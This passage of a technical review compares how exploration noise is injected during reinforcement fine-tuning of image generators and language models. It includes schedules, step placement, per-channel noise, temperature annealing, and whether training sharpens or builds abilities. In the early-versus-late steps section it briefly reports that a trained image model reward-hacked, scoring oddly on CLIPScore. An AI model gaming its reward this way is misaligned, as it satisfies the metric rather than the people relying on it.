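which is the Flow-GRPO schedule with a = √2, about 1.41. The enormous noise near $t$ = 1 scrambles the starting noise before it can shape the image.

#### Does a smaller a still qualify?

Flow-GRPO's noise schedule has a coefficient of 0.7, about half the √2 in the *Adjoint Matching* schedule, and Zou and colleagues note that the two are otherwise identical. Whether a scaled-down schedule still qualifies depends on which of two results in *Adjoint Matching* it has to satisfy.

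One result gives a condition under which the image is independent of its starting noise, and a family of schedules meets it. Substituting $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ into the condition shows that, in ideal continuous time, any positive $a$ makes the process independent of its starting noise at every time before the image is finished, so this holds for scaled-down schedules too. If $a$ is below $\sqrt{2}$, the condition fails, but only at the final instant, where the expression in it becomes infinite.

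The other result is that a fine-tuned model keeps the tilted distribution under any sampler only if training used exactly a = √2. This matters for deployment because developers usually want to use an ODE sampler. With any other value, the trained velocity no longer has the relationship to the score that converting between samplers relies on. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reserve the name "memoryless noise schedule" for this one case, and Flow-GRPO's schedule doesn't meet that stricter standard.

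In practice, a smaller a also preserves more of the starting noise, because a program can't use infinite noise at $t$ = 1. If it starts injecting noise at $t$ = 0.99 and the estimate of the finished image stays fixed, the PRECISE formula gives a correlation of 0.01 for a = √2 and 0.32 for a = 0.7 between the starting noise and the noise at $t$ = 0.5.

#### What the theory means for practice

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared their schedule with a constant $\sigma_t$ of 1, using ImageReward as the reward. The model trained with constant noise didn't reach a high reward and did worse on the other measures except diversity. This agrees with the example above, in which the biased process gained too few dogs.

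The theorem doesn't show that a = √2 gives the best results in GRPO. It assumes a KL penalty, which Zou and colleagues left out and Wang and Yu used only for GenEval. Without the penalty, training has no tilted distribution as its target. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the bias, and their high rewards don't contradict the theory.

The theorem also assumes accurate steps, and noise this strong needs many of them. When Domingo-Enrich and colleagues sampled a fine-tuned model in 10 steps, its ImageReward was −2.10 with memoryless noise and 0.61 without noise. When they sampled the same model in 40 steps, the scores were 0.88 and 0.78. A trainer that combined a = √2 with Flow-GRPO's ten steps and step rule would probably be scoring badly damaged images. PRECISE makes noise this strong usable at ten steps. Its default of 1.5 is close to √2, although Zou and colleagues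 chose it to balance exploration and stability.

### Training with noise and deploying without it

The DDPO experiment by Sheng and colleagues from section 1 also included higher levels of training noise. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older diffusion model, for 200 steps with ImageReward as the reward. Their noise scale $\eta$ is relative to the standard noise of DDPM, the original diffusion sampler. According to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, that standard noise is memoryless, so $\eta$ = 1.0 corresponds to a = √2 in a flow model. Flow-GRPO's a = 0.7 would therefore be about $\eta$ = 0.5.

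| Training noise, η | Equivalent a | ImageReward without noise | ImageReward with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.32 | – |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 1.70 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Slightly more noise than standard worked best in both columns, and much more was worse than the standard amount, at least without noise at deployment. The sampler in these runs keeps the right amount of noise even at high settings, so grain is unlikely to explain the drop at 1.5. The evidence for 1.2 in particular is thin. When Sheng and colleagues trained on PickScore instead, the three noise levels scored nearly the same without noise (21.11, 21.17 and 21.10, from a base of 20.69). But 1.2 again did better than 1.0 in a further test with FLUX.1 and a method that injects noise in only some of the steps.

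After every Stable Diffusion run, the model scored higher on its training reward when sampled with noise than without it. This does not necessarily mean that training made the model depend on noise, because the noisy sampler can be ahead before training starts. In a longer Stable Diffusion run on PickScore at $\eta$ = 1.2, its lead on ImageReward was 0.16 before training, 0.12 after 200 training steps and 0.01 after 1,200. The two samplers should be equivalent for a model that has not been fine-tuned, so the initial gap must come from imperfect predictions and a finite number of sampling steps. The gap widened sharply, to 0.56, only when training collapsed at step 1,476. In the FLUX.1 test, also at $\eta$ = 1.2, sampling without noise gave the higher ImageReward scores.

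Sheng and colleagues also prove that the gap becomes negligible in some simple models at any noise level. For general models, they prove only that it stays below a bound that grows with the square of $\eta$ when the noise is high. So in theory, higher training noise could reduce performance at deployment, but in these experiments the reduction was small compared with the gain from training.

### Training without injected noise

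DiffusionNFT and AWM, introduced in section 1, don't need step probabilities, so they can train on images from an ODE sampler. The starting noise is then the only source of variety. The sampler generates a group of images, a reward model scores them, and the trainer mixes each finished image with new random noise, as in the model's original training. The network learns to predict the velocity for these mixtures, and the reward determines how strongly each image pulls the model toward it or pushes the model away.

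Starting noise alone can produce the full range of images the original model can make, because the ODE and the ideal SDE have the same marginals. The noise that the trainer mixes in afterward adds no exploration, because the images have already been generated and scored. Since the trainer learns from whole images, it also doesn't need to divide credit among several random steps.

Zou and colleagues included DiffusionNFT in their comparison, with about three days of training for each method and 30 steps at test time.

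| Measure | Flow-GRPO | CPS | PRECISE | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (training reward) | 23.23 | 23.29 | 23.42 | 23.35 |
| CLIPScore (training reward) | 0.967 | 0.994 | 1.002 | 1.010 |
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.363 |
| ImageReward | 1.528 | 1.542 | 1.548 | 1.573 |
| Aesthetics | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.49 |

DiffusionNFT scored highest on CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and on ImageReward, a learned model of preference. It scored lowest on aesthetics and on HPSv2.1, another preference model. None of the four methods was best on every metric, so injected noise is not necessary for competitive results. DiffusionNFT did need more denoising steps. It trained with 25, and an attempt with 10 diverged after two days.

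Simpler methods that learn from finished images have done less well. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with fine-tuning on the best image in each group, fine-tuning on images weighted by reward, and training on pairs of the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO beat all three by a wide margin with the same group size. Since these methods also differ from DiffusionNFT in how they use bad images, the comparison doesn't show that injected noise made the difference. How a method learns from good and bad images may matter as much as where their variety comes from.

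## Does it matter where in the generation the noise is placed?

An image sampler can inject noise early, while the layout is forming, or late, while the model refines details. It can also add more noise to some parts of the image than to others. A language model can sample at a high temperature at the start of an answer and a low one later. Researchers have compared these choices in both kinds of model and often found that placement matters. Most of their experiments also change the total amount of noise, though, so the effect of placement is hard to separate from the effect of amount.

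### Early and late denoising steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *E-GRPO*, rank denoising steps by the entropy of the noise that the sampler injects. If the partly denoised image consists of $d$ numbers, a step of length $\Delta$ has entropy

$$h(t) = \frac{d}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta\big)$$

Only the noise size and the step length vary from step to step, so a high-entropy step is a noisy one. This entropy is different from a language model's policy entropy. Under the Flow-GRPO schedule, the early steps are the noisy ones, so comparing early steps with late ones also compares high noise with low noise.

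The team trained FLUX.1-dev with 16 denoising steps, using the preference model HPS as the only reward, and varied which steps the trainer updated.

| Steps trained | HPS (training reward) | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.311 | 0.388 | 0.231 | 1.089 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 0.348 | 0.231 | 1.252 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.232 | 1.324 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.231 | 1.250 |
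| All 16 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.231 | 1.169 |

Training on the first eight steps beat training on all 16 on every measure except CLIPScore, where it scored slightly lower. Training on only the first four steps matched or beat all 16 on three of the four measures. Training on the last eight did worst on HPS, the training reward, but the resulting images weren't worse overall, since they beat those from all 16 on CLIPScore and ImageReward. Zhang and colleagues attribute the odd CLIPScore pattern to reward hacking.

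Some of the first eight steps add too little noise to be useful on their own. Injecting noise only at step 2 produced clearly different images within a group. Injecting it only at step 6 produced images about as similar as copies of one image with 10% random noise added, which a reward model can't rank reliably. E-GRPO therefore merges a low-noise step with the steps after it into one long step with more noise. Only one such step is random in any group, and the sampler follows the ODE everywhere else, so any difference in reward comes from that step.

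Merging six steps every time gave a lower HPS (0.337) than merging two (0.382) or choosing the number to reach a set entropy (0.391). Zhang and colleagues argue that too much entropy makes a good direction hard to find in a few attempts. The excess noise described in section 4 may also lower the score. By the formula in that section, a merged step from 0.5 to 0.3 at a = 0.7 leaves noise of 0.373 instead of 0.300, an excess of 24%, compared with 4% for a single step from 0.5 to 0.4.

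The table's run for the first eight steps has the same 0.391 score as merging to a set entropy, and the other three scores match too, so that run evidently used the complete method. If the other runs in the table didn't merge steps, merging accounts for part of that run's lead.

### A moving window of noise

*MixGRPO* (Li, Cui et al., 2025) also restricts noise to the steps being trained. Its sampler adds noise in a window of four consecutive steps out of 25 and follows the ODE outside it. The window starts at the beginning of denoising and moves one step later every 25 training iterations, so training works on layout first and details afterward.

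The team compared this moving window with a window fixed at the first four steps and one placed at random in each iteration. They also ran Dance-GRPO, which adds noise at every step, and varied which steps it trained. Unified Reward, in the last column, is another learned preference model.

| Noisy steps | Trained steps | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 14 at random | 0.356 | 0.233 | 1.436 | 3.397 |
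| All 25 | 4 at random | 0.334 | 0.225 | 1.335 | 3.374 |
| All 25 | First 4 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 1.235 | 3.325 |
| First 4 | First 4 | 0.354 | 0.234 | 1.580 | 3.403 |
| Random window of 4 | Same 4 | 0.365 | 0.237 | 1.513 | 3.388 |
| Moving window of 4 | Same 4 | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 | 3.418 |

Removing noise from the untrained steps seems to matter more than choosing early steps. Both setups trained only the first four steps, and confining the noise to those steps raised all four scores. This is probably because, when all 25 steps are noisy, most of the randomness behind a reward comes from steps the trainer doesn't update. The noise schedules may also have differed, since Dance-GRPO normally uses the same noise level at every step.

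Training the early steps had no consistent advantage over training randomly chosen ones. With noise at every step, training the first four steps was better than training four random steps on PickScore but worse on the other three measures. With noise confined to the window, the fixed early window scored better on two measures and the random one on the other two. The moving window matched or beat both on all four. When the window stays on the early steps, the later steps contain no random choices for the trainer to reinforce, so they can improve only through the weights they share with the early ones.

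Placing the noise early can make training faster. Li and colleagues found that a faster, less exact ODE solver damaged images when they used it before the window of noisy steps, but not after it. Fixing the window at the start therefore let them use the faster solver for all the remaining steps. Each iteration then took 83 seconds, compared with 291 for Dance-GRPO with 14 trained steps, and ImageReward was still higher, at 1.624.

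### Noise for each part of the image

Within each step, Flow-GRPO adds the same amount of noise to every part of the image. *ExploreNet* (Li, Han et al., 2026) trains a second network to decide how much noise each part gets. Image models usually denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the latent has 16 channels, each a grid of numbers. Changing some channels rearranges the scene, while changing others affects only details.

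Before each denoising step, ExploreNet reads the latent, the time and the prompt, and computes a score for every number in the latent. It rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, limits them to between −1 and 1, and exponentiates them. The results are noise multipliers $s$ between 0.37 and 2.72, and the next latent is

$$x_{t'} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\; s \odot \epsilon$$

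where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays number by number. Because of the rescaling, the network can't simply turn all the noise up. It can give some numbers more noise only by giving others less.

#### Learning from the spread of rewards

A noise multiplier has no reward of its own, so Li and colleagues reward the network for producing groups whose images score differently from one another. If the rewards for prompt $p$ have a standard deviation of $S_p$, every noise draw in that prompt's group gets the advantage

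$$B_p = \frac{S_p - \bar{S}}{D}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average of these spreads over all the prompts in the batch and $D$ is their standard deviation. The network therefore learns to repeat the kinds of noise that led to a wide spread of scores.

A preliminary test supports this choice. The team generated 16 images per prompt and trained on eight of them. Choosing the eight with the widest spread of rewards gave a test score of 0.465, compared with 0.386 for a random choice and 0.258 for the narrowest spread. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the spread is narrow, tiny and mostly meaningless differences affect the updates as much as large ones would. A wide spread isn't always useful either, since noise that ruins half the images also produces one. The limits on the multipliers and a KL penalty toward ordinary noise reduce that risk.

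#### Results

The reward was GenEval2, in which a vision-language model answers questions about the objects, counts, colors and positions in each image. The image's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to acceptable answers, so one badly wrong detail lowers it sharply. Before fine-tuning, the image generator scored 0.238 on 80 test prompts. Over three training runs, Flow-GRPO averaged 0.496 and ExploreNet averaged 0.566. ExploreNet also had the higher average on all eight other measures, and human raters preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's 66% of the time.

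The extra network makes each update take 25% longer, but ExploreNet still led after equal training time, by 0.532 to 0.496. The developers discard the network after training and sample from the finished model with an ordinary ODE sampler.

The network learned which channels matter. Li and colleagues perturbed one channel at a time and measured how much the finished image changed. Across the 16 channels, the correlation between this change and the average noise multiplier was 0.60. On images from the original model, people rated the changes at 1.52 out of 4 for the channels with the smallest multipliers and 2.23 for those with the largest.

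#### Placement or amount?

ExploreNet's noise had about twice the average variance of Flow-GRPO's, so the team ran a control that multiplied all of Flow-GRPO's noise by 1.41 to match it. Each column below comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same random seed.

| Measure | Flow-GRPO | Uniform noise, doubled variance | ExploreNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 (training reward) | 0.498 | 0.437 | 0.567 |
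| Rating by GPT-4o, 1 to 5 | 4.55 | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| GenEval | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| VVRBench-Fast (layout) | 0.762 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| PickScore | 0.845 | 0.849 | 0.851 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.301 | 0.303 | 0.302 |
| HPSv3 | 8.31 | 8.42 | 8.66 |
| Aesthetics | 5.50 | 5.51 | 5.60 |
| ImageReward | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.26 |

On GenEval2, adding noise uniformly hurt performance, while ExploreNet's placement of the same amount improved it. Li and colleagues conclude that the shape of the noise matters more than its amount. The other nine measures support this less clearly. The uniform-noise control beat Flow-GRPO on seven of them, and it achieved about four-fifths of ExploreNet's gain on GenEval and about half on ImageReward. These are small differences between single runs, but they suggest that some of ExploreNet's broader improvement came from having more noise.

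The control also differs from the usual way of raising the noise level, in which the sampler strengthens its correction toward likely images as noise increases. The control and ExploreNet both added noise but kept the correction for a = 0.7. In section 4's example of a step from 0.5 to 0.4, doubling the noise variance without changing the correction leaves total noise of 0.470 instead of 0.400. Flow-GRPO leaves 0.415. The excess grows with the length of the step, which may be why ExploreNet helped less when training used 10 sampling steps instead of 25. With 10 steps, it scored 0.427 on GenEval2, against 0.415 for Flow-GRPO, and fell behind on three other measures.

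The multipliers also affect how strongly the trainer updates each part of the latent. The trainer calculates step probabilities as if the noise were equally strong everywhere, so a latent value with a multiplier of 2 gets an update four times as large as the exact probability would give. Some of the benefit may come from larger updates to influential channels rather than from the images the noise produced.

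With eight rollouts per prompt, ExploreNet scored 0.539, more than Flow-GRPO did with 24. Both runs generated 1,536 images per iteration, but ExploreNet's covered three times as many prompts. Flow-GRPO with eight rollouts scored 0.450, so the advantage of placing the noise well persisted in smaller groups.

### When injected noise hardly changes the output

All these methods assume that noise injected during denoising can change the result. *AR-CoPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that it barely does in Self-Forcing, a video generator that produces a video in chunks, each from its own initial noise. Self-Forcing needs only a few denoising steps per chunk because its developers trained it to imitate a slower model. Between steps, its sampler predicts the clean frames and adds fresh noise to them.

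The team fixed all the random numbers for a video and then replaced them selectively. New initial noise for one chunk changed the video substantially. New noise at any single later step changed almost nothing, particularly in later chunks, where the preceding video already constrains what can follow. This evidence comes from example videos, not a measured average, but it fits the training results, in which GRPO with an SDE sampler failed to raise the reward. That method holds the initial noise fixed and explores through the injected noise.

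AR-CoPO explores through the initial noise instead. It picks one chunk, mixes that chunk's initial noise $\epsilon^*$ with new noise $\delta^{(i)}$, and completes a video for each mixture:

$$\epsilon^{(i)} = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\;\epsilon^* + \sigma\,\delta^{(i)}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how far the candidates spread. All other random numbers are the same across the group, so any difference in reward comes from the chosen chunk. The sampler has no useful step probabilities, so the trainer substitutes a probability based on how close the model's prediction is to each candidate, and moves the prediction toward the candidates with higher rewards. The training reward, a combined score for video quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, rose from 7.76 to 8.51, but the total score on VBench, a separate benchmark, fell from 82.15 to 81.99.

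*π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested noise at the end of generation in robot policies that use flow models to turn noise into a short sequence of movements. On a task of putting a can of soup in a basket, adding noise to the finished movements couldn't replace adding it along the denoising path. When training didn't account for the added noise, learning failed at once. When training did account for it, success reached 74% to 78% with a noise variance of 0.01, about the same as with no injected noise, and fell to 60% or failed entirely at 0.1. Noise along the path did better, but only when training also used each individual denoising step, so the benefit didn't come from placement alone. Training on a randomly chosen step was more stable and more successful than always training on the same one, and the earliest step was not the best one to train.

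### Hot at the start, cool at the end

Language models have a similar choice between early and late tokens. (Noise in the weights avoids it, since it affects the whole answer.) Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, argue that the first tokens set the direction of an answer and later ones fill in details. Their method, exploratory annealed decoding, lowers the temperature as the answer gets longer. At token $n$, the temperature is

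$$T_n = \max\big(1 + T_{\max} - e^{n/d},\; T_{\min}\big)$$

where $d$ controls how slowly it cools. The usual settings are $T_{\max}$ = 1.2 and $T_{\min}$ = 0.1, and the sampler uses T = 1 for any standard opening phrase.

Section 3's example of a 2,000-token answer shows why annealing could work. At the best fixed temperature, about 0.95% of answers took the rare approach and avoided every slip. If the sampler uses T = 1.2 at the fork and T = 0.8 everywhere else, that share rises to about 2.1%. But if the fork comes late, when the temperature has already dropped to 0.8, the share is only about 0.3%. Annealing therefore helps only if the important choices come while the temperature is still high.

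#### The forking experiment

Yang and colleagues took partial answers to multiple-choice questions from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and sampled several continuations from different points. A majority vote among the continuations was more accurate when they branched off early. This shows that early branching is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the early tokens, because a continuation that starts early also resamples all the later tokens and has more chances to avoid a mistake in the original answer.

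The team also found that a model's uncertainty about the next token falls on average as an answer goes on. They cite a theorem from information theory to explain this, but the inequality they need holds for sequences whose statistics don't change with position, and the statistics of answers do change. For example, a model could write a fixed introduction and only then choose a method, so its uncertainty would rise partway through.

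#### Training with annealing

Yang and colleagues trained two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on math problems and compared annealing the sampling temperature with fixing it at 0.6, 1.0 or 1.2. Annealing gave a higher pass@16, but its lead shrank during training and was smaller with 16 rollouts per prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, but only when the minimum temperature was raised to 0.8, because cooler sampling could lead it to plausible wrong answers.

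The high-temperature phase is very short at first. With the starting value of $d$ = 25, the temperature falls below 1 after about five tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 19. The trainer raises $d$ by 5 at each training step, so after 100 steps those points come at about 96 and 390 tokens. Early in training, the method therefore samples most of each answer at a much lower temperature than any of the fixed alternatives. Some of its benefit probably comes from cleaner answers, since annealing also improved majority votes from models with no reinforcement fine-tuning, which had no learning for exploration to help.

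### Letting the model choose the temperature

The learned temperature policy in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* can adjust the noise to the content, whereas a position-based schedule relies on an assumption about where the important choices fall. At each token, the policy first decides whether to keep the current temperature. If not, it draws a new one from a probability distribution that it also controls. Training alternates between improving the token choices with the temperatures fixed and improving the temperature choices with the tokens fixed, using the same advantage for both.

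The learned policy set high temperatures in uncertain parts of multi-step reasoning and low ones for calculations, recalled facts and final answers. It can therefore use a high temperature for a hard decision late in a solution, which a schedule that only lowers the temperature during generation would rule out.

The table compares the samplers on two Qwen3 base models. Accuracy is an average over six benchmarks, and pass@8 over three.

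| Sampler | 1.7B: accuracy | 1.7B: pass@8 | 4B: accuracy | 4B: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| T = 1 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| T = 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Annealed, 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| Learned | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

Annealing gave almost the same results as a fixed temperature of 1.2. The comparison may be slightly unfair to annealing, because it used a minimum temperature of 0.1 even for the 4-billion-parameter model, while a larger model in the original experiments needed a minimum of 0.8. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that most of the noise should go to early tokens.

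The learned policy's advantage is more consistent, but its most impressive figure, a 4.7-point lead over annealing in pass@8 on the larger model, comes almost entirely from solving five more competition problems, one on the AIME and four on the AMC. The policy's accuracy lead of about one point is harder to explain by the average amount of noise alone, because fixed temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2 all did worse.

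The case for adding noise early is stronger for images than for text. Denoising always moves from coarse structure to fine detail, so the early steps determine layout whatever the prompt. A written solution has no fixed order like this, and the hardest choice may come halfway through. Even for images, the value of early noise depends on the reward. If the reward measures texture or small lettering, a sampler that explores only the layout may never produce images that differ in those details.

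## Can exploration noise lead a model to abilities it did not have?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement fine-tuning adds to a language model. Some think it mostly sharpens the model, making solutions it could already produce more likely. Others think it can build new skills by combining parts the model can already solve. If training only sharpens, exploration noise can at best bring out rare solutions the original model already had. If training can combine skills, noise may only have to turn up the parts for training to combine.

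### When does a model already have a solution?

In a literal sense, training can't give a language model an answer it didn't already have. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without truncation the model could in principle write any text up to its length limit. Training therefore doesn't change the model's support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical definition. A question is in a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the checker. Whether a question is in the support therefore depends on n. A question that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of being in the support with 1,024 samples and a 56% chance with 8,192. When all n samples fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, which is 2.3% for 128 samples and 0.04% for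 8,192.

### Evidence for sharpening

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using thousands of attempts per question in most tests. Their main example was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it for an unusually long time and took steps to keep it exploring. On a puzzle called leg_counting, the trained model solved 28% of questions in one attempt, and its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the base model 40%. On the 2024 AIME, with 8,192 attempts per question, the base model solved 93.3% and the trained model 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

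Sharpening is clearest in a graph-coloring task. The trained model solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts.

The table counts questions across all the math and non-math benchmarks for each pair of models.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
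| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Even if training had left every success rate unchanged, luck in sampling would have produced some gains and losses, in roughly equal numbers. Luck alone could explain the Phi-4 model's 16 gains and 23 losses, but ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains and 175 losses are much too uneven. Some of ProRL's gains also look real, since it stayed ahead of its base model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest budgets tested.

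Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and separately with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions. On the Minerva science and math benchmark, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the base model reached 63.2%, the supervised model 66.9% and the DAPO model only 55.2%. The loss under DAPO was therefore not inevitable, since the same network could evidently hold a wider range of solutions.

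More randomness in individual tokens also does not guarantee a wider range of answers. In ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

Coverage does not always shrink. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 training checkpoints on grade-school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Pass@256 was measured on 128 problems, so its gain is about three problems. Bangera and Gupta still favor the sharpening view, partly because the model's internal activations revealed planted arithmetic errors about equally well at every checkpoint. This result covers only one kind of error in one small model and doesn't test whether training improved planning.

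### Is training the same as sharpening?

If reinforcement learning only sharpened the base model's distribution, sharpening it directly should work about as well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power (here the fourth) and rescales, making likely answers much more likely without training. On MATH-500, a fairly easy problem set, power sampling improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points in three models. On the harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain, while reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%.

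This result counts against pure sharpening, though not decisively, because power sampling is only approximate in practice and worked poorly on long answers. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

A second experiment shows that most of the improvement depends on a small share of token choices. The base model wrote each answer, but the team inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from training.

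In a separate run with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is just short of significance. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256. The hybrid kept more of the base model's variety, which may be why it did better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

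### Building long solutions from short ones

The argument that a model can gain new skills starts with how success rates multiply across steps. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, it solves $0.7^5$, or about 17%. At the original 30% rate, a group of eight rollouts has a 94% chance of including at least one success on a given step, but only a 2% chance of including a full solution. Training can therefore improve the steps through ordinary sampling long before it could reinforce the full solution.

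Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea on four invented algebraic systems, so that models could not have memorized the answers. One system imitates the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine. Combining the settings A,C,Z and B,B,C means adding the letters position by position, which gives B,D,B. The others involve coded movements along a line, knitting instructions and a Rubik's Cube. The team used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 problems, each requiring one operation. The 800 test problems required two to five operations in a row.

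Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable after training, meaning that the success rate reached at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was 60%. Success on whole problems tracked the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96 except in some base models that failed nearly everything. However, the training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

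Whether these are new abilities depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. A model with a 0.24% success rate per attempt fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If it succeeded at least once, Wu and colleagues would count the problem as within the base model's support. The two sides agree more about the mechanism than their conclusions suggest. Training sharpened the individual steps, so whole solutions that had been too rare to find in practice became common.

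### When the parts do not combine

The multiplication argument holds only if a model that can do each step can also string the steps together. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a case where this fails. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. After supervised training on both operations, three small models performed each almost perfectly on its own. By the multiplication rule, they should have solved nearly every combination of two to four operations, but they solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts on each.

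Qu then applied GRPO to combined problems, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Some models had first been trained on 100 or 300 combined problems with worked solutions. The table gives pass@1 before and after GRPO, and the figures after GRPO are averages over three runs.

| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
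| Plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The Gemma model's score jumped from zero because GRPO had a few rare successes to reinforce. Before GRPO, the model solved none of the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models could perform the same operations, but their scores stayed at zero.

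In other experiments, too, practice on separate steps was a weak substitute for practice on whole problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on single skills did not reliably carry over to tasks that combine them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model first learned from three-step examples and then went through 300 training steps of reinforcement learning. Practice on single steps raised its accuracy on unseen four-step problems by 10.0 points, to 14.8%, while practice on three-step problems raised it by 37.8 points, to 42.6%.

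*Composition-RL* (2026) shows the benefit in larger models by training them on pairs of existing problems joined together. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the improvement is clearer evidence of better reliability on longer problems than of a new ability.

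### Starting from zero

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a striking positive result. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into programming problems with a new syntax that no model could have seen. On one family of these problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a pass@128 of zero. Plain GRPO made no progress, as expected when every rollout earns the same reward.

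The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They resumed training from a checkpoint in this phase, now rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

The number of samples helps explain the long wait. At 48 prompts and 16 rollouts per step, 450 steps produce about 346,000 rollouts. Even a success rate of 0.01% would yield about 35 complete solutions. Failing 128 attempts is therefore weak evidence about what a long training run can find. But random sampling was not enough on its own here, because the model needed partial credit before it produced complete solutions even rarely.

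Models that use tools show a smaller gain. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, with the second depending on the first result. Given 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not and failed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger in a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems, where nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised training. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift toward search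 strategies the base model already used and to better use of the results.

### One perturbation for a whole answer

Some solutions are rare because they need the same unusual choice many times. Suppose a proof works only if the model chooses an uncommon method at five points, and the model chooses it 10% of the time at each. If the choices are independent, the model will choose that method at all five points in one answer out of 100,000, on average.

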